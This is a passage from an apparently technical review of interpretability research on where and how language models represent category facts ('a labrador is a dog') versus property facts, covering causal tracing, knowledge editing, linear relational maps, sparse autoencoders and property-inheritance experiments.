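Even a single fact can be traced to different layers depending on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such methods, traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, rephrasing moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but the shifts are nearly as large as many of the differences between DARC's concepts. Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) reports that Qwen3's peak moved from layer 8 to layer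 14 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

### Traced layers are a poor guide to editing

If a better-controlled study traced category facts to layer 8 and property facts to layer 20, one might expect to change a labrador's category by editing layer 8 and its properties by editing layer 20. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind this expectation, that an edit works better at a layer where tracing has found that particular fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing after averaging both over many facts, whereas this study compared them for each fact.

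Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. The researchers scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, this score had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect, so edits were slightly less successful where the effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

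They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The increase was small partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held when the researchers scored rephrased prompts or effects on similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or switched to another dataset.

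Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject. In the task closest to tracing, they added the noise and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

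They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, and that it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works best. But they object to treating the location it identifies as the best place to intervene.

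So even if tracing located facts about categories and facts about properties in different layers, that would not show that one can edit the two kinds of fact independently. Likewise, a successful edit at a layer would not show that the model had stored the fact there.

Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up on additional models in which the choice of layer again predicted editing success better than tracing did. However, how closely tracing matches editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Because these correlations compare layers rather than individual facts,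 even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

### One fact, several routes

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mismatch. It studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, both much newer than GPT-2. For each question about a subject, it looks for a set of layers that can process the subject well enough for the model to answer, but that fails if any one layer is removed. One fact can have several such sets of different sizes, so a given set is not necessarily the smallest possible.

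For example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The researchers first find the earliest layer after which they can freeze the activations at "Angela Merkel" without losing the answer. They then try to skip layers before that point by passing the activations from one chosen layer directly to a later one, and giving the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't needed to process Merkel's name. The researchers make the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeat the search from there.

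For most facts, the resulting set contained several layers with gaps between them. When the researchers let the search continue into higher layers, they usually found at least one other set that produced the answer. These alternatives were longer and deeper than the route the model normally takes. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by interrupting a necessary step in this process, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

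If this is right, no single layer holds the fact that "a labrador is a dog". A category fact and a property fact could use some of the same layers and some different ones, and each could have a backup route that appears only when a researcher blocks the usual one. Averaging thousands of traces for each topic, as Burger and colleagues did, would hide most of this.

### Entities and relations

In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that models store knowledge about relations separately from knowledge about entities, and partly in attention. In (labrador, is a, dog), the labrador and the dog are entities and "is a" is the relation. The researchers traced 1,207 facts through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, adding noise to the words that express the relation rather than to the subject. Restoring activations helped most in early layers at the relation words, in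 middle attention layers at the last of those words, and in late layers at the end of the prompt.

Some of this shift follows from the method. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", noise on "is in downtown" cannot affect the earlier activations at "Space Needle", so restoring them changes nothing. The important positions therefore had to be at or after the relation words. Attention also has to carry information from those words to the end of the prompt, so it may matter because it moves information rather than because it stores it.

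The editing results are harder to dismiss. When Wei and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL from the relation side, the model passed 99.99% of their relation tests but only 27.9% of their entity tests. When they edited from the entity side, it passed 99.9% of the entity tests and 96.1% of the relation tests. GPT-J showed the same imbalance. The two kinds of edit are clearly not interchangeable, but two independent stores would not obviously produce this imbalance. The paper gives no scores for the unedited models, so we can't tell how much of the 96.1% is due to the edit.

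The distinction between entities and relations is different from the one between categories and properties. Both "a labrador is a dog" and "a labrador has four legs" contain entities and a relation, so even if the model stored entities and relations separately, that wouldn't show whether it handles "is a" and "has" in different places.

### Comparing relations in newer models

Some later studies do compare one relation with another. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP units in Llama-2 that respond to a particular relation, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. They picked 3,000 units for each of 12 relations and found most of them in the middle layers. Switching off a relation's units made the model worse at facts of that type, including facts about subjects the researchers had not used to find the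 units. Switching off 3,000 random units made little difference. However, the sets overlap, and switching off one set sometimes made the model worse, or better, at an apparently unrelated relation. If "is a" and "has" behave like these relations, we should expect them to depend on partly different units in the same middle layers.

Part of the difference may arise after the model has processed the subject. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used what attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, contributed just before the answer to identify which of five relations a passage expressed. Accuracy reached 91%, but fell to about 65% when they used only the part of those contributions drawn from the last token of the subject, which was always the entity mentioned first.

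*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) comes closest to a layer-by-layer comparison that includes category relations. Diera and Scherp gave Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words and trained a probe at each layer to tell whether, for example, the second word named a broader kind ("dog", "animal"), a narrower kind ("dog", "beagle") or an opposite. Accuracy peaked at different layers for different relations, but the peaks were broad and their order changed from model to model. They conclude that there are no distinct relation layers. They also report that the evidence centres on the middle of the network, but they calculate this centre by averaging the layer numbers weighted by accuracy, which gives a result near the middle if accuracy is similar across layers. They did not test parts or other properties.

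By contrast, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced several forms of knowledge about rules, including formulas and verbal descriptions, through GPT-J and two Qwen models, and found that the forms depended on different ranges of layers. The form in which a prompt expresses knowledge can evidently affect where tracing locates it, so a study of "is a" and "has" would need to control for form as well as topic.

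Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, studied both category and part relations, but in BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions. He used 3,600 pairs of concepts, divided equally among category relations, part–whole relations and relations of function or cause. A simple classifier reading the original model's activations chose the right group 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But pairs with the same type of relation did not cluster together until Gawin trained BERT on the task, so the original activations contained information that distinguishes "is a" from "part of" but were not organised by that distinction. Because the prompt supplied both concepts, the experiment tested whether BERT's activations show how two concepts are related, not where BERT stores the fact that a dog is an animal or that a car has wheels.

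## Reading a thing's category and properties from the model's activations

The activation at "labrador" could represent "dog" and "four legs" along different directions even if both depend on the same layers. To test this, researchers need to know what the activation contains and how later layers use it.

### From the subject's activation to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 facts per model that the model completed correctly. To find out when information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, they stopped the final token from attending to the subject in a block of neighbouring layers. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which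 express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final token apparently receives information about the relation, ownership, before it receives information about Beats Music.

By the upper layers, the subject's activation contains much more than the answer to the prompt. Geva and colleagues took the activation at the subject's last token in an upper layer and converted it directly into a ranking of tokens, as the model normally does only after its last layer. For "Chromecast", GPT-J's top tokens included the category "device" as well as "Audio", "HDMI" and "Google", which relate to its properties.

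To measure this across many subjects, the researchers collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and checked how many of the activation's top 50 tokens were among them. In the upper layers, the share approached 50%. In the vectors that enter the first layer, even a subject's highest-scoring token averaged only 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of this information. The researchers call this process enrichment. They set the outputs of MLP layers or attention to zero for ten layers at a time and found that early MLP layers were its main source. The measure counts any associated word, even one that names neither a category nor a property. For example, the list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

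In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the answer from the enriched activation. The weights of these heads often linked subjects to answers, so the MLP layers are probably not the only place where facts are stored. For the labrador, this account suggests that early layers supply "dog" and "barks" together, and that attention heads in later layers extract whichever one completes the prompt.

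### One linear map for each relation

How do the later layers get from the subject to the answer? Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations, a single linear map comes close to what they do:

*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and *o* is the last-layer activation that the model converts into its answer. Each entry in the matrix *W* is the rate at which one number in *o* changes with a small change in one number in *s*. The researchers calculated *W* from the model for each of eight examples of a relation, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", and averaged the results. The constant *b* is also an average over these examples. *W* underestimated how much *o* changes, so they multiplied it by β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

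They tested each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own. Causality measures whether reversing the map can change the model's answer. To make Miles Davis a guitarist, for instance, they took the *o* of someone who plays the guitar, *o*′, and calculated the change to *s* that should produce it:

Δ*s* = *W*<sup>†</sup>(*o*′ − *o*)

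*W*<sup>†</sup> is an approximate inverse that leaves out the weakest directions in *W*. The researchers added Δ*s* to the activation at "Miles Davis" and checked whether the model's top answer became "guitar".

Their data cover 47 relations, including one for categories (an object's superclass) and several for properties. The table gives some results for GPT-J. The second column of numbers is the average number of subjects left for testing after the researchers set aside the eight examples and removed facts the model got wrong.

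| Relation | Different answers in the data | Subjects tested | Layer | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's superclass | 10 | 53 | 7 | 85% | 93% |
| Substance's phase of matter | 3 | 30 | 7 | 87% | 97% |
| Fruit's outside colour | 9 | 12 | 5 | 78% | 83% |
| Fruit's inside colour | 6 | 10 | 7 | 65% | 93% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 16 | 3 | 88% | 99% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 90 | 6 | 6% | 31% |

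The category relation scores well, but phase of matter scores slightly higher. The 7-point gap in faithfulness between superclass and outside colour is smaller than the effect of a single fruit, since each of the 12 test fruits accounts for more than 8 points. The best layers for the category and the three properties are also close together, ranging from 5 to 7.

All four relations differ far more from the chief executive relation than from one another. Hernandez and colleagues found that maps worked worst when the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because one layer can't linearly encode so many possible names. The number of possible answers seems to matter more than whether the fact is about a category or a property.

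When a relation has few possible answers, a map can also score well on faithfulness by luck. With β set to zero, the map ignores the subject and always gives the same answer, yet faithfulness still averaged 17% across the relations, compared with 59% at the chosen setting. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) treats causality as the better measure for this reason. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested similar maps in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and compared them with always giving the most common answer. The maps scored 33 to 37 percentage points higher, so they capture something about individual subjects, but less than the raw scores suggest.

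These results show that a linear map can read both kinds of fact, but they don't show that the two lie in separate directions. Hernandez and colleagues measured superclass on one set of subjects and colour on another, and the causality test scores only the relation being edited. If an edit using the superclass map made the model call a banana a vegetable, the test would count it as a success even if the model no longer described bananas as yellow.

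### Why some facts are easier to read

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same wide range in OLMo-3-7B, a much newer model. Faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the difference lay in the subject's activation rather than the relation. To test this, they built a map from prompts that specify no particular relation, of the form "{subject} is known for", and applied it to each subject's activation. They then checked how highly the map ranked the answer that the model gives when asked about, say, the capital.

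Across 28 relations, these rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. An answer was easier to read linearly if it was already prominent in what the model associated with the subject. When the model wrote freely about cities, it mentioned the right country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about people, it mentioned their fathers only 11% of the time. The gender of a first name was an exception. A linear map could read it well even though names are not "known for" their gender, because with only two possible answers, the correct one didn't need to be prominent.

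The study covered people, countries, companies and other named things, so it did not retest superclasses or fruit colours. If the pattern extends to them, "dog" and "barks" should both be easy to read from "labrador" because they are prominent associations, while the number of bones in a labrador's tail should be hard to read. The difference would depend on how prominent the association is, regardless of whether it is a category or a property.

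### A geometry of categories

If categories have their own directions, how do the directions for "animal" and "bird" fit together? Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, summarise the argument. It starts from the idea that a concept's direction should be useful for control. Moving an activation from bird towards fish should change which animal the model is likely to mention, but not how likely it is to mention an animal at all. For that to work, the vector for "bird" should equal the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it:

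(*bird* − *animal*) · *animal* = 0

In an invented example with two numbers per concept, animal is (2, 0), bird is (2, 1) and fish is (2, −1). The refinements, bird minus animal and fish minus animal, are (0, 1) and (0, −1), both perpendicular to animal. Moving from bird to fish changes only the second number, so the animal score, the dot product with (2, 0), stays at 4.

This arrangement would suit property inheritance. If a model read "breathes" from the first number, changing its representation of an animal from bird to fish would leave "breathes" unchanged. "Flies" is harder to read from these two numbers, because a probe on the second would also classify penguins as flying. Giving flight its own direction would require a third number, with robin at (2, 1, 1) and penguin at (2, 1, −1). Park and colleagues' prediction is about the directions for broader and narrower categories, so it doesn't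 settle whether models have a separate direction for a property like flight.

Their evidence comes from the model's unembedding vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, which the model uses in its final step to score possible next tokens. These vectors are weights, so they are the same for every prompt, and they relate to the words a model can output rather than to what it has computed about a subject. The method also requires each concept to be a single token, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. That study examines intermediate layers and includes longer names, such as Babe Ruth, who is classed as a baseball player. According to Nava and Wyart, it shows that a linear map can predict the activation for a broader concept from the activation for a narrower one.

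### Word statistics can produce the same geometry

Nava and Wyart argue that this geometry could arise simply from which words appear near each other in text. They measure how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, using a quantity close to

log[*P*(both words) / (*P*(first word) × *P*(second word))]

Researchers found that how often two words appear near each other falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into a hierarchy of kinds. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, learns from these co-occurrences. Its vectors can therefore be calculated from the leading eigenvectors of the table of co-occurrence values, which are the strongest patterns in the table.

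Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular tree, these patterns divide the hierarchy from the top down. A simplified case with four words, in two branches of two, shows why. Each word has a value of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its branch and 0.2 with each word in the other branch.

| Pattern | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | + | + | + | + | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 |
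| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 |
| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

If *a* measures how often words in the same branch appear together, and *b* measures the same for words in different branches, the broad division has strength 1 + *a* − 2*b* and the narrow ones have strength 1 − *a*. The broad division is therefore stronger whenever words in the same branch appear together more often than words in different branches (*a* > *b*).

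The researchers looked for this order in word2vec vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, sampling many 15-word trees from WordNet. In both cases, the strongest patterns matched the prediction much better than when they shuffled the words. They also repeated Park and colleagues' test of perpendicular refinements on vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The refinements were again nearly perpendicular to the broader category.

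So co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, and finding it in a model is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also conclude that usefulness doesn't drive this organisation. Their experiments give weaker support for that conclusion, because their theory covers word2vec, not transformer training. They also tested only single-token words with one sense in the sample.

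The explanation makes a sharp division between categories and properties less likely, at least in these vectors. Co-occurrence data show that "dog" appears near "animal", but not that a dog is a kind of animal. "Dog" also appears near "bark", which should bring those two vectors closer for the same reason. Nava and Wyart tested only category hierarchies, so how properties fit into this geometry is still unknown.

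### Sparse autoencoders and TaxoSAE

Instead of looking for directions that a model already has, one can train a second network to divide the activation into separate parts. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting an activation *h* as a long list of features *z*, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructing the activation from the list:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),  *h*′ = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

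ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the difference between *h*′ and *h* while penalising the total size of the features, which pushes the network to use few of them at a time. Each feature adds its own direction to the reconstruction, so a researcher can increase or decrease a feature and put the edited activation back into the language model. But ordinary training does not assign features to concepts. One concept may be spread over many features, and someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

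In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) assigned the concepts in advance. They built two sets of 360 facts each. *Animal* covers 18 animals in six classes, such as mammal and bird, and groups the classes into vertebrates and invertebrates. Each animal has a value for each of 20 properties, including number of limbs, diet and ability to fly. *Bio* gives 20 invented people 18 facts each, such as birth city and employer. Its hierarchy groups the kinds of fact, not the people. For example, birth city comes under place of birth, which comes under life places.

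The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on each set until it answered all the training questions correctly. The *Animal* set included questions about categories, such as whether a cow is a mammal, and about properties. They then froze the model and trained three autoencoders on its activation at the end of the prompt. The first autoencoder handles individual animals. The second takes the first one's reconstruction and handles classes, and the third takes the second one's reconstruction and separates vertebrates from invertebrates.

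Each autoencoder has one feature, or slot, for every kind at its level, one for each of the 20 properties, and 10,000 free slots for everything else. For "How many years does a cow typically live?", both autoencoders should activate "typical lifespan", along with "cow" in the first and "mammal" in the second.

The training labels name only the animal and the property. An alignment loss provides the training signal for broader categories by adding up the probabilities of the animals in each one. If the first autoencoder gives cow 0.5, bat 0.2 and eagle 0.3, then mammal gets 0.7 and bird 0.3, so training pushes the second autoencoder towards mammal. The same step is repeated to get from mammal to vertebrate. On *Bio*, removing this loss reduced both reading and editing performance to about the level of randomly chosen features. Training also penalises correlations between the slots for categories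 and the slots for properties.

### Swapping and suppressing kinds

On *Animal* questions about individual animals, the first autoencoder identified the right animal 84% of the time, the second the right class 87%, and the third the right top-level group 90%. The second was right only 48% of the time on questions about a class itself. The third was right 51% of the time on questions about vertebrates or invertebrates in general, which is no better than guessing.

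The system could also classify some animals that the autoencoders had not seen. On questions about 24 such animals, the second autoencoder picked the right class 64% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The first autoencoder had no slot for these animals and usually picked a close relative, such as cow for pig or salmon for tuna.

To test whether the slots control GPT-2's output, Guo and colleagues swapped one kind for another. For the question "What covers a cow's body?", they set the cow slot to zero, turned on the eagle slot, and let GPT-2 continue from the edited activation. The swap succeeded if GPT-2 produced "feathers". They compared TaxoSAE with ordinary autoencoders, for which they picked the feature that responded most specifically to each concept once training was done.

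| Test | *Animal*: TaxoSAE | *Animal*: ordinary | *Bio*: TaxoSAE | *Bio*: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after a lowest-level swap | 43.6% | 40.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| Correct answers after a middle-level swap | 27.6% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 12.2% |
| Second autoencoder reads the new group after a lowest-level swap | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 71.1% |

The best result, 84.7%, comes from *Bio*, where a swap changes what the question asks about a person, for example from birth city to employer, but not what kind of thing the person is. On *Animal*, where the swap does change the kind, TaxoSAE's advantage over ordinary autoencoders is small. For middle-level swaps it is 2.1 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.4 points between training runs.

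Guo and colleagues also trained a flat version on *Bio*, with the slots for all three levels in one autoencoder. It read the levels about as well as the stack, but only 5.5% of its lowest-level swaps succeeded, compared with 84.7% for the stack. Changing one slot left the slots for the broader groups unchanged, so the edited activation contained conflicting information. The researchers didn't try changing all three slots together, so we don't know how well the flat version would do in that case.

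On *Animal*, the second autoencoder identified the new animal's class after every swap, but GPT-2 gave the new animal's property less than half the time. The autoencoder processed the edited reconstruction directly, whereas GPT-2 had to use its remaining layers to produce an answer from it. An autoencoder can therefore identify an activation as an eagle's even when the model doesn't answer "feathers".

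In the suppression test, the researchers turned down a concept's slot until the model answered at most 5% of the questions about that concept correctly. Accuracy on the suppressed concept fell to 0–2%, largely because the procedure required a low score. The more informative result is that accuracy on the other concepts stayed at 91–100% across both datasets. With ordinary autoencoders, suppressing an animal class lowered accuracy on the other classes to 43%.

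Suppressing "cow" without harming "eagle" shows that one can separate two animals, but not that one can separate a cow's category from its properties, since the edit is meant to remove the model's answers about the cow's properties.

### What the property slots contain

A property slot records which property the question asks about, not the animal's value for it. The "typical lifespan" slot is active for questions about a cow's lifespan and an eagle's, but it contains neither number. The autoencoders divide the prompt into a subject and a relation, which is closer to the distinction Wei and colleagues studied than to the distinction between "a cow is a mammal" and "a cow has four legs". To test that second distinction, a researcher would have to change "mammal" while keeping "four legs", and then do the reverse. Guo and colleagues' swap and suppression tests edit only the slots for kinds.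 Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to the question by looking for subspaces involved in property inheritance.

The separation TaxoSAE achieves comes largely from its training, which labels the slots and penalises correlations between the two types. The penalty may matter little, since removing it on *Bio* left accuracy in reading individual relations at 100% and lowered successful swaps only from 84.7% to 80.6%. The ordinary autoencoders are better evidence that GPT-2 already kept the two types apart, because they were not trained to separate them. On *Animal*, a single selected feature identified the property in question 84% to 88% of the time and the animal 61% of the time. However, the researchers used labels to select those features, and they had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on thousands of questions that combined the same animals and properties.

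Guo and colleagues repeated the *Bio* experiment on a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. There, 60.5% of lowest-level swaps succeeded at the layer they had chosen and 76.2% at the best layer. They did not repeat *Animal*, so the results for actual kinds of thing come only from a fine-tuned GPT-2 small. All of these edits change an activation while the model processes one prompt. The weights stay the same, so the next time someone asks what covers a cow's body, GPT-2 gives its original answer unless the researcher repeats the swap.

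## Do models infer properties from category or from similarity?

When a model outputs "robins fly", it may have inferred this from the fact that robins are birds, or it may be repeating a statement from its training data. An experiment on property inheritance has to rule out the second explanation. Researchers have done this by inventing either the animal or the property.

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested whether models apply a category's properties to an invented animal. The researchers gave 22 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J, pairs of texts such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and the same text with "penguin" instead of "robin". The models gave the property a higher probability in the correct text 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This apparent inheritance did not hold when the researchers inserted a distracting sentence, "A dax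 is a penguin", just before the conclusion and compared "a wug can fly" with "a dax can fly". Average accuracy fell to 47.2%. GPT-J scored as much as 26.2 points below chance, so it usually attributed the property to the wrong invented animal, the one mentioned last.

Similarity also mattered for real animals and objects. Misra and colleagues tested models on 49,280 pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". Accuracy was up to 25 points lower when the wrong concept resembled the right one than when the researchers picked it at random. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) found that examples and instructions in the prompt improved property inheritance. But a small change to the task showed that some models were using shallow cues.

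### Invented properties for real categories

Rodriguez and colleagues used an invented property, asking models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" A model is unlikely to have learned anything about daxable robins, so its answer should depend on how it relates robins to birds. If it uses only the category, it should extend the property equally to robins and penguins. If it uses only similarity, it should extend the property more readily to robins than to penguins, and might even extend it more readily to a bird-like non-bird than to a penguin.

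Testing typical birds can't distinguish these accounts, because they are both members of the category and similar to it. The researchers therefore also needed atypical members and similar non-members. They took 2,016 category–member pairs from a database of object concepts, covering 44 categories from food and tools to birds. They matched these with an equal number of non-members, half very similar to the category and half very dissimilar. The examples below, for garden tools, show the similarity score in brackets and the probability Gemma 2 9B gave to "Yes", as a share of the total for "Yes" and "No".

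| | More similar | Less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Garden tool | Shovel (0.83): 99% | Hose (0.72): 76% |
| Not a garden tool | Spear (0.81): 55% | Ham (0.13): 1% |

The model extends the property more readily to the hose than to the spear, even though the spear is more similar to garden tools, so category evidently matters here. But the model also extends the property more readily to the shovel than to the hose, and it narrowly gives the wrong answer for the spear.

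The researchers repeated the experiment with two measures of similarity. The word-sense measure comes from text and gives each meaning of a word its own vector, so the animal bat and the baseball bat have different vectors. SPoSE comes from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship. It reflects visual and conceptual features, and by this measure a bee (0.92) is more similar to birds than a penguin is (0.82). Neither measure is completely independent of category. For example, SPoSE has no vectors for broad categories, so the researchers made one for "bird" by averaging the vectors of individual birds.

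### What the models answered

The researchers tested four models trained to follow instructions. An answer counted as correct if the model preferred "Yes" for a member or "No" for a non-member. They call the share of correct answers taxonomic sensitivity. Guessing would give 50%. The table also shows how strongly the probability of "Yes" correlated with similarity.

| Model | Correct, word-sense | Correct, SPoSE | Correlation, word-sense | Correlation, SPoSE |
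|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 79% | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 79% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 85% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The correlations exaggerate the role of similarity. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so even a model that used only category would produce a positive correlation. Comparing members with members and non-members with non-members is more informative. Within each group, all four models on average gave "Yes" a higher probability for the more similar items. They still mostly favoured "Yes" for dissimilar members and "No" for similar non-members, except that Llama 3 on average favoured "Yes" for non-members that SPoSE rated as similar.

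Similarity also affected accuracy. Llama 3 scored 7 points lower with SPoSE. Both versions of the test use the same members, so the drop must come entirely from the non-members. These are half of the pairs, so accuracy on them fell by about 14 points.

Whether a meaningless property was phrased with "is" or "has" made little difference. When Rodriguez and colleagues replaced "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the questions, no model's score changed by more than a point. This test doesn't compare category facts with property facts, because being daxable is also a property. If the premise and question used different properties, with a premise that birds are daxable and a question about whether robins have feps, the models preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of cases.

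The models were less consistent when the question was reversed. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that all birds are. But when the researchers swapped the two nouns in the member pairs, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" only 49% of the time, and the other models did so 24% to 38% of the time. This is consistent with similarity playing a role, because similarity as these measures define it is the same in both directions, unlike a strict hierarchy. However, people also generalise from robins to birds, so "Yes" isn't necessarily a mistake.

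### How distributed alignment search works

To find out how the models reach these answers, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS looks for a subspace, a set of directions in the activation, that plays a particular role in the computation.

1. The researchers propose a simple computation that the model might perform. Here, the model judges whether *B* is a kind of *A*, combines this with the premise that *A* is daxable, and answers "Yes" if both hold. They look for the judgement "*B* is a kind of *A*".
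2. They choose two prompts that should differ in this judgement. The base prompt might ask about birds and orchids, where the answer is "No", and the source prompt about birds and robins, where it is "Yes".
3. They multiply each activation *h* by a rotation matrix *R*. This describes the same activation with a new set of perpendicular axes.
4. They copy some of the rotated numbers from the source into the base, leave the rest alone, and rotate the result back. The model then finishes processing the base prompt.
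5. If the copied numbers carry the judgement, the model should now answer "Yes" for orchids. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to make this work on a set of training pairs, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the judgement lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The other axis is then (0.8, −0.6).

| | Original numbers | Along (0.6, 0.8) | Along (0.8, −0.6) |
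|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (5, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| Source | (0, 10) | 8 | −6 |
| Base after the swap | (8, 4) | 8 | 4 |

Both original numbers change, but only one rotated number does. Copying either original number alone would have mixed the judgement with whatever else the activation contains.

Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many rotated numbers to copy. They trained it on 3,000 questions, then counted how often a swap produced the predicted answer on new questions. They included swaps in both directions and swaps between prompts with the same answer, which should leave the answer unchanged.

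A trained rotation might impose an effect that the model doesn't normally use. To test for this, the researchers trained DAS to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". DAS always did worse on this task, so the main result isn't only a product of the training. The result still depends on the assumption that a rotation is the right kind of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated.

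The swap might also be simply replacing "orchid" with "robin", which would work for the example above. The paper that introduced DAS found a similar problem in a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, but could be broken down into the identities of the words. Here, though, a subspace that carried only the noun would fail on many pairs, because the source and base often concern different categories. For example, copying "doll" into a question about birds should produce "No", even if the source question was whether dolls inherit a property of toys.

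### Where the judgement lies

Swaps at the category in the premise, such as "birds", worked poorly, which is expected because the model hasn't reached "robins" by then. Swaps worked much better around the last token of the second noun, at layer 10 of 32 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. They also worked at the final token of the prompt in later layers, where the model produces its answer.

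To find out whether the subspace encodes category or similarity, the researchers first trained DAS only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so either category or similarity could explain the right answers. They then tested the learned subspace on pairs where the two conflict (dissimilar members and similar non-members). Accuracy fell substantially on these pairs in all four models, which suggests that the subspace relied partly on similarity.

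DAS may have picked up similarity just because the training set allowed it, so the researchers also trained it on the full mixture, where only category gives the right answer every time. The table shows the best result at any layer and token, first on new questions from the mixture and then on the conflicting pairs.

| Model | SPoSE: mixed | SPoSE: conflicting | Word-sense: mixed | Word-sense: conflicting |
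|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 63% | 86% | 81% |
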